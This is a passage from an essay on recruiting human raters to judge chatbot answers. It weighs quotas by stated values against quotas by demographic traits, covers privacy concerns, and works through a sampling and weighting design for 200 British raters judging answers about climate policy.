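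Two people can give the same answer to a question about their values and mean different things by it. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh et al., 2025) asked 1,079 Americans which values they saw in posts on X. Everyone who judged a post saying that not all disabilities are visible thought it expressed concern for others, and no one thought it expressed tradition, but they disagreed substantially about humility. Two volunteers who both say they value humility may therefore want different things from a chatbot. The study does not show that such differences follow demographic lines, but if they do, a quota on "valuing humility" would select for different attitudes in different groups. Asking people to choose between concrete answers reduces the ambiguity. A developer can also check whether a screening answer predicts ratings equally well in each group.

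Collecting attitudes intrudes on people's privacy, and inferring them may be worse. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a value profile is a guess about beliefs that a person may not want to reveal. It can also be wrong, since the same ratings may come from different values. They propose letting people write or edit their own profiles, which is feasible because the profiles are in plain language. European data-protection law gives special protection to political opinions, religious beliefs and ethnic origin, so a demographic quota does not avoid the problem. Either way, a developer can delete the screening answers once it has chosen the raters and calculated their weights, unless it needs them to compare groups.

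The most serious objection is that an attitude quota can leave out people's experience. A developer could fill every place for "people who want chatbots to respect religion" with members of the majority faith, and the raters might all miss an insult to a smaller faith. Phillips and Young argued, about parliaments, that people learn things from their position in society that others with the same opinions may never learn. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that representing people by values they endorse may be fairer than representing them by traits they never chose. That is a good reason not to assume that a woman holds "women's values". But employers and governments have often excluded people because of such traits, so fairness still requires checking whether those people are in the pool. Sorensen and colleagues recommend collecting demographic data for that purpose.

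### A combined design for 200 raters

Suppose a developer has the budget for 200 British raters to judge a chatbot's answers about climate policy. The developer wants to learn how the public as a whole judges the answers and what people in the countryside notice about them. For example, advice to give up a car and take the bus may be useless in a village without buses, whatever the reader thinks about climate change.

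The developer posts 30,000 invitations to random addresses, as Climate Assembly UK did. If 5.8 percent of people reply, as they did then, it will have nearly nine volunteers for every place. It reserves 160 places for a core that matches the population and 40 for extra rural residents. It can set the core's quotas with the rounding rule from the 2026 simulations, multiplying each group's share by 160, rounding down, and giving any leftover places to the groups with the largest remainders. The table applies this rule to the population figures that Climate Assembly UK used. A real project would need newer figures and a quota for region as well.

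| Trait | Places in the core of 160 |
|---|---|
| Climate concern | 83 very, 53 fairly, 15 not very, 8 not at all, 1 other |
| Age | 35 aged 16–29, 38 aged 30–44, 40 aged 45–59, 47 aged 60 or over |
| Gender | 81 women, 79 men |
| Education | 58 with few or no qualifications, 58 with middle-level ones, 44 with higher ones |
| Ethnicity | 139 white, 21 from ethnic minorities |
| Home | 131 urban, 29 rural |

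The computer draws the core by lottery and is allowed to miss each target by one person. This makes it easier to meet all the quotas at once and leaves up to two places for people of other genders, whom the figures did not cover. Some places may still stay empty. Epstein and colleagues matched a sample of 281 Americans on age, ethnicity, gender and party but could not fill 17 of the places for people aged 55 and over, so they gave more weight to the posts from older participants' feeds. If too few unconcerned people volunteer, the developer can likewise give their ratings more weight, provided it reports how few volunteered.

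The 40 extra rural residents come from a separate lottery among the remaining rural volunteers, with no quota on climate concern. Rural people may be more or less concerned than the country as a whole, and a quota based on national figures would hide any difference. If a good poll of rural residents exists, the developer can base a quota on it.

The pool of 200 now has 69 rural raters, or 34.5 percent, although rural residents are 18 percent of the population. When estimating the public's view, the developer therefore gives each rural rater a weight of 0.52 and each urban rater a weight of 1.25, then checks that the weighted pool still matches the public on climate concern. By the standard formula for weighted samples, the 200 raters provide about as much information about the public as 178 equally weighted ones. But the additional rural raters make the estimate of rural residents' views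 more precise. If rural raters split 60 to 40 over an answer, the standard error is 5.9 percentage points, compared with 8.2 for the 36 rural raters in a proportional sample.

All raters judge the same 50 answers, and each also judges 150 others. Each shared answer gets 200 ratings, enough to estimate a difference between rural and urban raters with a standard error of about 7 points. The other 30,000 ratings cover 10,000 answers, with three ratings each. Raters can also write a sentence explaining what is wrong with an answer, so even one person who notices the missing bus can tell the developer.

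The developer can also use the shared answers to test its quotas. If climate concern predicts almost none of the disagreement about them, the developer can drop that quota next time and save the cost of a poll. It can also group raters by how they judged some of the shared answers and see whether those groups predict the remaining judgments better than stated concern or demographic traits do. Sorensen and colleagues generally got their best predictions from value profiles and demographic traits together, so keeping both may be worthwhile. Because more than 1,500 volunteers are left over, the developer can also run the comparison that Sana and colleagues' experiment lacked, by training a second model on the ratings of 200 of them chosen at random, without quotas.
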